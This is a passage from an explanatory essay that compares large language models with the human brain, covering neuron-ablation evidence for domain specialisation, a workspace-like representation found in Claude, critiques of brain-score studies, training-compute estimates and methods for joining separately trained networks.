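| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
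| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The difference between domains appeared in all six models. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing the domains, nearly recovered all four. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they turned off its language neurons, the model still got the physics right but its grammar broke down. Turning off its physical-reasoning neurons instead made it write fluent sentences that got the physics wrong.

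This is the pattern that neuropsychologists look for in patients, and it is much better evidence for modular organisation than earlier work on LLMs offered. The averages in the bottom row slightly overstate it, though. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 comparisons within a domain, and several of its tasks are very similar, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, which is still far more than the loss in other domains.

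### How separate are the domains?

An overlap of 3.0 per cent sounds like almost nothing, but chance would produce far less. If two tasks each used a random fraction p of the neurons, the expected overlap would be

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p),

which for p = 0.001 is about 0.05 per cent. Han and colleagues adjusted the overlaps only for a diagram, so the figures of 12.9 and 3.0 per cent are raw and we can compare them with chance directly. Tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would.

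In the smallest model, two random sets of 1,311 neurons would have one or two neurons in common. Two tasks from different domains share about 76 of their most important neurons (an overlap of 3.0 per cent), which is about 6 per cent of each task's set. Two tasks in the same domain share about 300 (an overlap of 12.9 per cent), a little under a quarter of each set.

Some of the sharing across domains is probably uninteresting. Every task ends with the model producing a word, and some neurons may help with that whatever the subject. Important neurons also cluster in the middle and later layers, which makes them overlap more than neurons drawn at random from the whole network would. But the sharing grows as the researchers include less important neurons.

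| Share of neurons kept for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance | Accuracy lost within a domain (one model) | Accuracy lost across domains (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
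| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The columns for lost accuracy come from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the 5 per cent level, ablating neurons that matter for one domain lowers accuracy in other domains by nearly 17 points. Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues rightly point out, but chance does not explain the loss of accuracy. The most important neurons are specialists, while a much larger population of less important neurons contributes to several kinds of task.

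This also partly reconciles the results of Han and colleagues with those of Hanna and colleagues, whose circuits contained 0.7 to 3 per cent of a model's connections. Han's sets of neurons also show a weaker division when they are that large, and at 5 per cent their overlaps of 14.1 and 10.2 per cent are close to Hanna's 15 and 11. The comparison is loose because Han's team counted neurons and Hanna's counted connections.

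The size of the losses also depends on the type of ablation. Giving a neuron its value from the other prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues replaced activations with each neuron's average value, the loss within a domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 points for physical reasoning in the same model. The division between domains remained, but the losses were small. They are the fairer comparison with patients, because a brain injury is more like losing a signal than receiving a false one. They suggest that the rest of the network can perform much of the task without its most specialised neurons.

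### Are these the brain's divisions?

Han and colleagues assigned each task to a domain according to which human brain network should handle it, but nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks. For those tasks, the match with the brain depends on what researchers generally believe about each network. They can reasonably expect questions about feelings to engage the theory-of-mind network, and sums to engage the multiple-demand network. If scans showed otherwise, the models would still separate the four kinds of task, but the division would be less like the brain's.

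The match is weakest for the multiple-demand network, which matters most to the question of general intelligence because people use it for almost any hard problem. Ablating the formal-reasoning neurons in LLMs lowers performance in the other three domains by only about 3 points, so these neurons seem largely specialised for mathematics and logic. A true counterpart to the multiple-demand network would become more important as tasks of every kind got harder, but the experiment did not compare hard and easy versions of its tasks.

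Social reasoning shows the weakest division. Its neurons affected social tasks more than other tasks, but when the researchers shuffled the domain labels at random, they got a difference at least as large about 7 per cent of the time. The figure was 15 per cent when they compared how much social tasks suffered from losing social neurons and from losing other neurons. Neither result is significant by the usual standard, though the differences go in the same direction in all four domains. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a study of 13 models, presents evidence that LLMs link reasoning about minds with working out what a speaker means. However, its results depend heavily on the localiser, and its estimate for the same prediction was 0.59 with one localiser and 0.19 with another.

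The four domains could simply reflect differences in vocabulary. Physical tasks mention candles and bowling balls, social tasks mention praise and shame, and a network could sort them by topic without reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 1 means the groups match the four domains exactly and 0 means they match no better than chance, grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78 and grouping by the best measure of text similarity scored 0.39. After the researchers controlled for text similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, though the effect was much smaller with the measure that captures the meaning of whole sentences. Topic therefore explains only part of the division.

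They also ran the procedure on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks and failed the rest, usually because it ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. This shows that the method doesn't find four domains in every model that represents the words.

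The comparison is weaker evidence that the division comes with ability, because a method that looks for the neurons behind a correct answer finds little when the model gives no correct answers. It also includes no models between 0.124 and 24 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the division develops gradually or appears at a particular size. Among the six large models, the division does not get steadily sharper with size. Overlap within a domain is 3.5 times overlap across domains in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 times in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 times in the largest.

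All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. The tasks also require an immediate answer, whereas newer models often write out long chains of reasoning first. Han and colleagues' result may hold for such models, but that would need testing.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found no brain-like division in the older Llama 2 and two related models. They linked skills to sets of test questions, and those questions to the modules (components of the network) that mattered most for answering them. The resulting groups of skills did not match psychologists' categories, such as memory, language and social cognition. Further training of the modules linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of random modules, and training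 the whole network worked best. They compare LLMs to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised areas rely heavily on exchange with one another.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains lie side by side in mostly the same layers, and only language has many in the early layers. A method that compares whole components would therefore find the domains mixed together in nearly all of them. Bhandari and colleagues' training experiment is harder to reconcile with that finding. If a skill depended only on its specialist neurons, training the components that contain most of them should have helped more than training random ones, but it did not.

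### Why divide without an energy bill?

The brain has a reason to specialise, because neural activity uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy and a brain uses less if each task needs only a few of its cells. An LLM's loss does not depend on how many of its neurons are active, so it has no such reason to specialise. If an LLM develops a division of labour anyway, saving energy cannot be necessary for it.

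Han and colleagues propose interference as the reason. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require narrowing down the suspects, working out a motive, and checking whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals would interfere with each other. Interference can also occur during training, when a change to the weights that improves physical reasoning may damage the weights that social reasoning depends on. Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks can lose old skills in this way when they learn new ones.

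Two tasks can interfere with each other when they share a weight. Suppose one weight, w, serves two tasks, with a loss of (w − 1)² on the first and (w + 1)² on the second. The best compromise is w = 0, which leaves a loss of 1 on each task. A training step on the first task that moves w to 0.2 lowers that task's loss to 0.64 and raises the second's to 1.44. With a separate weight for each task, both losses could fall to zero. But if both tasks had a loss of (w − 1)², sharing the weight would do no harm, and training on either task would improve the other.

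So interference should produce separate neurons for tasks that need different calculations and shared neurons for tasks that need similar ones. That fits the results, including the remaining overlap between domains. But Han and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they did not vary the amount of interference. The idea could be tested directly by training otherwise identical networks on mixtures of text that cause different amounts of interference, and checking whether more interference leads to a sharper division of labour.

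Han and colleagues also compare brains and LLMs to bats and whales, which evolved echolocation separately. When unrelated systems arrive at the same solution, the problem itself probably favours it. But LLMs are less independent of brains than whales are of bats, because they learn from text written by people, whose brains have separate networks for language, physics and other minds. An LLM could pick up some of this division from the way people write about these subjects. This is less of a problem for the image networks that separated faces from objects, but they cover only a small part of what brains do.

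The result still supports the first half of the gradual argument, because one general training procedure, with no modules built in, produced parts specialised for several kinds of reasoning. But these parts developed together, as Cannell thinks the brain's did, so they are not a precedent for joining separate networks.

### Something like a workspace

Keeping calculations apart solves only part of the detective-novel problem, because the deduction also has to use the motive. In global workspace theory, the brain's workspace shares information between processes that are otherwise separate. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a counterpart in Claude, the family of LLMs made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

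They call a set of representations "workspace-like" if it has five properties: the model can report the set's contents in words, it can bring a concept into the set when instructed, it uses the set for intermediate steps in reasoning, many different operations can use the same content, and most of the model's processing goes on without the set. They don't claim to have found the brain's workspace.

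Gurnee and colleagues began with reportability. At each word, an LLM keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of changes to that list that would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of gradients that it uses. Averaging over many texts identifies what the model is generally able to talk about, regardless of what it is about to write. At most about 25 of these patterns are strongly present at any moment, and the combinations they can form make up the "J-space". It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

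The researchers tested its role by swapping concepts. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word never appears. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

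A swap might work only because the pattern for "ant" already contains a trace of "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animal with swapping the number directly. The animal swap took effect in earlier layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

A workspace should also make the same content available to many operations. When the researchers replaced the pattern for France with the pattern for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Of 192 such swaps, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 put the right new answer first, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because the lens does not capture them well. These success rates of 40 and 53 per cent are good evidence that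 a common store exists, but only weakly support the claim that everything passes through it.

In the clearest test of the last property, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish pattern for the French one. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence among the Spanish ones. All these tasks depend on the language of the passage, but only reporting the language or reasoning about it depended on the J-space.

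Blocking the J-space as a whole gave a similar result. According to Anthropic, Claude still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost its higher-order abilities. Because the J-space affects difficult thinking on many subjects, its role is closer to that of the human multiple-demand network than the role of any of Han's formal-reasoning neurons is. But the multiple-demand network is a set of brain regions, while the J-space is a common format for information that neurons throughout the middle layers can use. The evidence for specialised neurons and the evidence for a workspace also come from different models. Connecting them would require showing that the neurons specialised for arithmetic or social inference exchange their results through the J-space.

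Other laboratories can apply the lens to open models, but they cannot check the Claude results themselves. Anthropic did invite outside comment, including from Dehaene and his collaborator Lionel Naccache, as it explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the team, which revised its report partly in response.

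Gurnee and colleagues list several differences between LLMs and the brain. An LLM has no obviously separate processors for its inputs. Within a single step, its information travels only forwards, from one layer to the next, while the brain's workspace is thought to send information back in loops. The researchers saw some competition for the J-space, but could not tell whether it resembles the sudden burst of activity that marks entry to the workspace in people. Their lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it misses many ideas that take several words to express.

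## Where does the comparison with the brain break down?

Han's and Gurnee's teams looked inside models for something like the brain's organisation. A more common method is to give a person and a model the same text and test how well the model's activations predict the person's brain activity. People often cite high scores on this test to support claims like Cannell's that LLMs and the brain's language areas perform mostly the same computations.

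### How a brain score works

Suppose people read 384 sentences in an fMRI scanner. The scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and gives one number per voxel for each sentence. Researchers also run the sentences through an LLM and record the activations in one layer. For GPT2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, that means 1,600 numbers per sentence. For each voxel they fit a regression,

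predicted activity = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀a₁₆₀₀,

where the a's are the activations and the w's are weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the recordings. A regression with more weights than sentences can fit almost anything. So the researchers hold back some sentences, predict the brain's response to those, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.

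Brain recordings are noisy, and even a perfect model could not predict the noise. Researchers therefore estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any model could reach, and divide the model's correlation by it. A correlation of 0.16 with a ceiling of 0.32 gives a brain score of 50 per cent.

In the best-known study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings: fMRI scans of people reading short passages, signals from electrodes on the brains of people reading single sentences, and fMRI scans of people listening to stories. GPT2-XL reached close to 100 per cent of the ceiling set by noise in the recordings on the first two sets and 32 per cent on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better (r = 0.44).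 Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

A score of 100 per cent means only that the model reached the ceiling, which was a correlation of 0.32 for the first set of recordings and 0.17 for the second. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation predicted, so GPT2-XL predicted about 10 per cent of the variation in the first set and 3 per cent in the second.

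### What the score measures

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found a flaw in the test. Earlier researchers had chosen the held-back sentences at random, so a regression could be trained on three sentences of a passage and tested on the fourth. This made prediction easier because brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. To see how much this helped, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language, which treated sentences from the same passage as similar and sentences from different passages as unrelated. On the passage recordings, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL.

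They then held back whole passages and asked how much of GPT2-XL's success simple features could explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM predicts 4 per cent of the variation in a voxel, simple features predict 3.5 per cent, and both together predict 4.5 per cent. The LLM adds 1 of its 4 points to what the simple features predict, so the simple features account for three-quarters of its success.

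One of the simple features was a static word embedding, which represents a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence, whether "mouse" means an animal or a computer device. The table gives the percentage of variation that each set of features predicted in the two passage-reading experiments.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.34 | 3.14 |
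| The same, plus static word embeddings | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| The same, plus word senses and grammar | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

In the second experiment, length, position and static word embeddings predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When the comparison was calculated voxel by voxel and averaged over participants, these features accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of what GPT2-XL predicted in the two experiments. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL predicted. On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

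The same team extended the analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). When whole passages were held back for testing, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer had reliably higher brain scores, unless the comparison included static word embeddings, which do badly at both. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that networks with random weights scored well above chance, which suggested that the design of LLMs is brain-like even before training. But Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate explained over 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL predicted.

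They acknowledge that their critique covers only three small sets of recordings, and that of 28 studies that used other recordings, only one chose its test sentences at random. A feature that encodes a word's position in a sentence may also capture part of how the brain understands sentences, because in the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises from word to word as the meaning of the sentence builds up.

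Evidence from other recordings is more favourable to the models. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) compared 32 network designs at 100 stages of training. Brain scores rose with the networks' ability to predict words, with correlations of 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for magnetic recordings, although Hadidi and colleagues point out that brain scores and word prediction can diverge as training continues. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) found that GPT-2 predicted activity across many brain areas in 304 people listening to stories.

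The correspondence is probably real, but explaining it is harder. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used scans of 112 people who had heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Models predicted activity in similar brain areas in all three languages. But models that take account of context did not consistently predict it better than static word embeddings, and deeper layers did not match later stages of processing in the brain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models and the brain share stable information, probably about word meanings, but that this is little evidence that they process it in the same way. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth suggest a related explanation, that learning to predict words leads a model to discover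 features of language that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity.

A model and a brain can produce the same result by different procedures, as two of Marr's cash registers can. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that one layer of an LLM may hold thousands of features, any combination of which could be responsible for a good prediction of brain activity. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), there is no agreed standard for a successful match, because neuroscientists do not know the brain's stages of language processing well enough to check a model against them. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reports that none of 146 comparisons passed a demanding series of tests. That result deserves little weight, because the paper is a single-author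 preprint and counts a comparison as a failure if it fails any one test.

More capable models do not reliably have higher brain scores either. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic rise in scores from models with about 7 billion parameters to models with about 14 billion.

### Specialised models and specialised brain areas

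Most of these studies use one model to predict the whole language network or the whole brain. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (September 2026), Sourati, Wu and colleagues instead tested whether a model specialised in one kind of thinking best predicts the brain areas that do that kind of thinking. They made "expert" versions of three models for six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. They made some by instructing the model to focus on the domain, and others by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on text from that domain. They located the matching brain regions using a database that pools the results of published scans.

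In each region they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. By chance, the matching expert would rank 3.5 on average. For example, if the six matching experts came 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd, 2nd and 3rd in their own regions, their average rank would be 2.5, one place better than chance. The table shows the average result for 62 people across three sets of recordings.

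| Base model | How the experts were made | Places better than chance | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 (Meta) | Instruction | 0.49 | under 0.001 |
| LLaMA-3 (Meta) | Fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Instruction | 0.17 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.033 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Instruction | 0.26 | 0.058 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Fine-tuning | 0.36 | under 0.001 |

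The matching experts did better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and recordings, and significantly so in 12. But inside its own region, the matching expert's correlation with brain activity was only about 0.001 higher than that of the other experts. Specialisation also barely changed the accuracy of predictions for the whole brain, with gains of 0.1 per cent for instructed and 1.0 per cent for fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3, neither significant.

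This design avoids much of the trouble with ordinary brain scores. All six experts process the same stories, so word position and word rate are the same for each and cannot explain why the social expert does better in social areas. Sourati and colleagues also tested irrelevant specialisms, such as expertise in zebra stripes or training on pirate English, which did not produce the pattern. Vocabulary could still explain part of the pattern. The instructed experts did better than models given lists of words from each domain instead of instructions in seven of nine comparisons, but no better in the other two.

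Instructions worked about as well as fine-tuning, even though they don't change a model's weights. So the models probably already contained representations suited to each domain, and the instructions made them more prominent. This result fits what Han and colleagues found by switching off neurons, and adds evidence from human brain recordings, which their study lacked. It supports the idea that LLMs represent several of the subjects that the brain's networks specialise in, but it doesn't show that LLMs reason about those subjects in the same way as the brain.

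### The differences that matter to the argument

The differences in how brains and AI systems learn matter most to the argument, because general intelligence includes learning to deal with new domains.

One difference between AI systems and the brain is how they learn. A training program works out how to change each weight in a network by sending an error signal backwards through all its layers, a method known as back-propagation. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, notes that researchers generally consider this implausible in biology. Nerve fibres carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second, matching set of connections to send exact errors back.

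Another learning rule fits the brain better. In temporal difference learning, an agent keeps a prediction of future reward and corrects it whenever events turn out better or worse than it predicted:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (reward + next prediction − old prediction),

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rat hears a tone before it gets food worth 1, and nothing follows the food. If its prediction at the tone is 0.4 and α is 0.5, the error is 0.6 and the prediction rises to 0.7. Next time the error is only 0.3. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described this rule in the 1980s. According to the AI news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, it was years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system works by the same rule. Developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods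 that learn from reward, though they still use back-propagation to change the weights.

A difference in learning rule weakens mainly step 4, the inference from biological history to AI.

The brain's layout may matter too. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru, in *How deep is the brain?* (2023), point out that every area of the cortex exchanges signals directly with structures beneath it, whereas most artificial networks pass information up through a stack of layers. For example, three cortical areas that help control eye movements are traditionally pictured as a chain, but each also sends its own signals to a midbrain structure that controls the eyes. Suzuki and colleagues think layered networks probably lack principles that make brains fast and flexible. The contrast is weaker for LLMs than for simpler networks, because all of an LLM's layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers. Nobody has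 yet shown which abilities, if any, a network loses without parallel loops like the brain's.

A larger difference is the amount and kind of experience each learns from. The Transformer article's author learned to drive with 50 supervised hours, while the system in Waymo's driverless cars has travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 130,000 times as far. This comparison makes the human look like a more efficient learner than they were, because they started with some sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. But the ability to use what they learned elsewhere is also what makes people's intelligence general.

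This gap has narrowed in places. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns to predict how scenes change, could move objects it had not seen before on command. LLMs can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but they still depend on far more language than any child hears. One group reported that models trained on about as much language as a child hears predict brain activity well. However, that study chose its test sentences at random, and Hadidi and colleagues found that a baseline trained on no text does about as well under those conditions.

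People also keep learning throughout life, whereas an LLM's weights stay fixed after training. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday may do better on Tuesday without anyone's help, but an LLM will probably repeat the mistake unless something in its input warns it. Simply continuing to train the LLM can damage old skills through the interference described earlier. Stone adds that the brain stays active between conversations, while a chatbot computes nothing until the next message.

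Episodic memory, the memory of particular events, lets a person remember Monday's mistake after it happens once. An LLM can refer exactly to anything in its current input, but loses it when the input ends. The harness, the software around the model, can partly make up for this by saving notes from one session and putting them into the next, so the model can read on Tuesday that it made a mistake on Monday. Notes are good for facts and instructions but a poorer substitute for practice, since reading how to ride a bicycle is not the same as having learned to. The important question for step 3 of the argument is whether a fixed model with good notes can keep improving at an unfamiliar job or stops at the level its weights allow.

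Brains also control bodies and have drives. Suzuki and colleagues note that structures beneath the cortex release dopamine, serotonin and other chemicals that affect motivation, attention and memory throughout the brain. LLMs have no hunger or fatigue, and most have no body. But a system can solve problems without wanting anything for itself if people supply the goals. A body probably matters more for learning what happens when you push, drop or pour something. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and others think AI needs such learning to reach human level. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on systems that predict the effects of actions.

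### Counting operations

Training compute offers a numerical comparison between brains and AI systems. Stone gives the human brain 86 billion neurons with about 7,000 connections each, or 6 × 10¹⁴ connections in all. Assume that each passes on a signal once every two seconds on average, and count each signal as one operation. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

6 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²³ operations.

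The largest estimate of training compute that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times the human figure.

The human figure is very uncertain. Cannell's two estimates for the language areas differ because they count different things, and the choice of what to count also changes the result for the whole brain, as this table shows.

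| Operations counted per signal | Thirty years of a human brain | Largest training run ÷ human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 17 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 0.17 |

If imitating one signal took 10,000 operations, a human lifetime would involve about six times as much computation as the training run. The average rate of signals is also uncertain.

The comparison shows that the number of operations doesn't determine ability. GPT-3's training took about as many operations as the lowest estimate for a human, yet GPT-3 could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can. If that estimate is right, either the brain learns more from each operation or it starts with an advantage. It probably does start with one, because evolution shaped its layout, drives and learning procedure over hundreds of millions of years, which the calculation leaves out.

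An LLM learns from text on far more subjects and in far more languages than any person could read, so the ratio of 1,700 compares compute used to learn different things. It therefore does not show that AI training wastes all but one operation in 1,700. The ratio alone also does not establish that a far more efficient, brain-like algorithm exists, though some researchers infer from such figures that one could be discovered.

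### Useful predictions and misleading inferences

The comparison with the brain has been most useful as a source of ideas to test. Kunihiko Fukushima based the Neocognitron, an early image-recognition network and a forerunner of AlexNet, on cells in the visual cortex. Han and colleagues took their four domains from human brain scans, and Gurnee and colleagues took the properties of a workspace from a theory of consciousness. In each case, researchers used the brain to decide what to look for, and an experiment on the model could have shown that it wasn't there.

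The comparison misleads when people infer an AI system's abilities from its resemblance to the brain. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, distinguishes the goals of behaving like a human, working like a brain, and solving an engineering problem. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Image networks that predicted visual cortex activity well could still misidentify a picture after someone added noise too faint for people to notice. Chess programs beat every human player but do not play the way humans do. GPT2-XL came close to the maximum brain score on two sets of recordings, but nobody would call this 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters generally intelligent.

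It is just as risky to conclude that an AI system cannot do something because it works differently from the brain. In 2024 Stone wrote that predicting the next word could not provide the problem-solving abilities that AGI needs, and gave ChatGPT's failure to play checkers as an example. By 2026, according to Transformer, LLMs could carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight, though they still produced their answers by predicting one piece of text after another.

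## Can networks built for separate subtasks be joined into one general system?

Step 3 of the argument is a claim about engineering, and engineers have tried several ways of acting on it. They can join separately trained networks, and in at least one experiment the joined pair gained an ability that neither network had alone. Building a general system this way is harder. So far, engineers have either trained the connection for a particular combination of skills or started with a component, usually an LLM, that was already fairly general.

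### Connecting two frozen networks

Flamingo, which DeepMind presented in 2022, answers questions about pictures. Its developers joined an image network to an LLM and kept the weights of both fixed. They added new layers between those of the LLM to give it access to the image network's output, and trained only these additions. The new layers at first multiplied their output by zero, so the LLM wrote exactly as before, and training then gradually increased the influence of the pictures. Given 32 examples of each task, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 tests.

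The new layers use cross-attention, a calculation that selects relevant activations in one network and adds them to another's. In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) used it to join a large general language model to a small specialist one, both from Google's PaLM 2 family. Their method, CALM, has four steps.

1. Run the same text through both frozen models.
2. Take the specialist's activations from every fourth layer and multiply them by a matrix W, which converts them to the size that the large model uses.
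3. At each position in the text, compare the large model's activations with the specialist's converted ones, and give each of the specialist's a weight according to how relevant it is.
4. Add up the specialist's activations in proportion to these weights, and add the total to the large model's own.

In symbols,

new activations = L + attention(L, W × S),

where L stands for the large model's activations and S for the specialist's. Training changes only W and the weights inside the attention calculation.

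To test whether joining the models creates a new ability, Bansal and colleagues trained the specialist on 25,000 codes, short strings of letters that each stood for a whole number. The large model could do arithmetic but had not been trained on the codes. The joined model had to solve sums written in code. If "kx" stands for 10, "pol" for 22 and "rt" for 24, the answer to kx + pol − rt is 8. The researchers trained the connecting layers on examples that used only 20 per cent of the codes.

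| Task (per cent correct) | Specialist alone | Large model alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace codes with numbers | 98.1 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| Do sums with ordinary numbers | 4.2 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Do sums written in code | 0.7 | 0.0 | 84.3 |

Memorising the training examples cannot explain the 84.3 per cent. Each sum contained at least three codes picked at random, so the chance that all of them came from the 20 per cent used in training was at most 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But the score is also well above the 67 per cent or so (0.929 × 0.720) expected from a system that first replaced the codes and then did the sum. The connecting layers probably learned something about this kind of sum as well, so the new ability may not be purely a combination of the two old ones.

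The experiment is also a small, real version of the imaginary mind that needed ten parts, because the score on coded sums stayed near zero until the two models were connected. But the jump was confined to one narrow task, so it was not a sharp threshold for general intelligence.

The gains were smaller on practical tasks. Bansal and colleagues joined a large PaLM 2 model to a small one trained on languages with little text online, and the pair translated 175 of 192 languages into English better than the large model alone. The number fell to 115 when the small model lacked this extra training, and to 43 when it was replaced with an untrained network. So most of the gain came from what the small model had learned.

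They also compared joining with the obvious alternative, which is to train the large model itself on the specialist's data.

| Test | Large model after further training | Joined pair |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (score out of 100) | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Writing code from a description (per cent correct) | 43.0 | 32.2 |
| Explaining code in words (score out of 100) | 29.0 | 32.6 |
| Maths problems in languages with little text online (per cent correct) | 19.8 | 21.4 |
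| Maths problems in widely used languages (per cent correct) | 27.1 | 33.1 |

Further training taught the large model more about the new subject, especially writing code, but damaged skills it already had. Joining the large model to the specialist preserved those skills, and the connecting layers needed only 5 to 7 per cent of the specialist's data. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to keep adding abilities to one system.

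A general system would have to combine its parts in ways that nobody had prepared it for, but Bansal and colleagues had to supply examples of the combined skill, such as reading codes in order to do sums. The joined models generalised to new codes, but the researchers did not test a combination of skills for which the connecting layers had seen no examples. They also joined only two models at a time and left larger groups to future work.

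### Experts inside one model

The most widely used way of dividing a model into parts is mixture-of-experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word or piece of a word. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them at any moment. In most of its layers the router chooses 8 experts out of 256. If it picks experts 3 and 7 for a word and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the layer's output is

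0.6 × E₃(x) + 0.4 × E₇(x),

where x is the input and E₃(x) is what expert 3 computes from it. This fits Salatiello's formula, with the router as r and the weighted sum as g.

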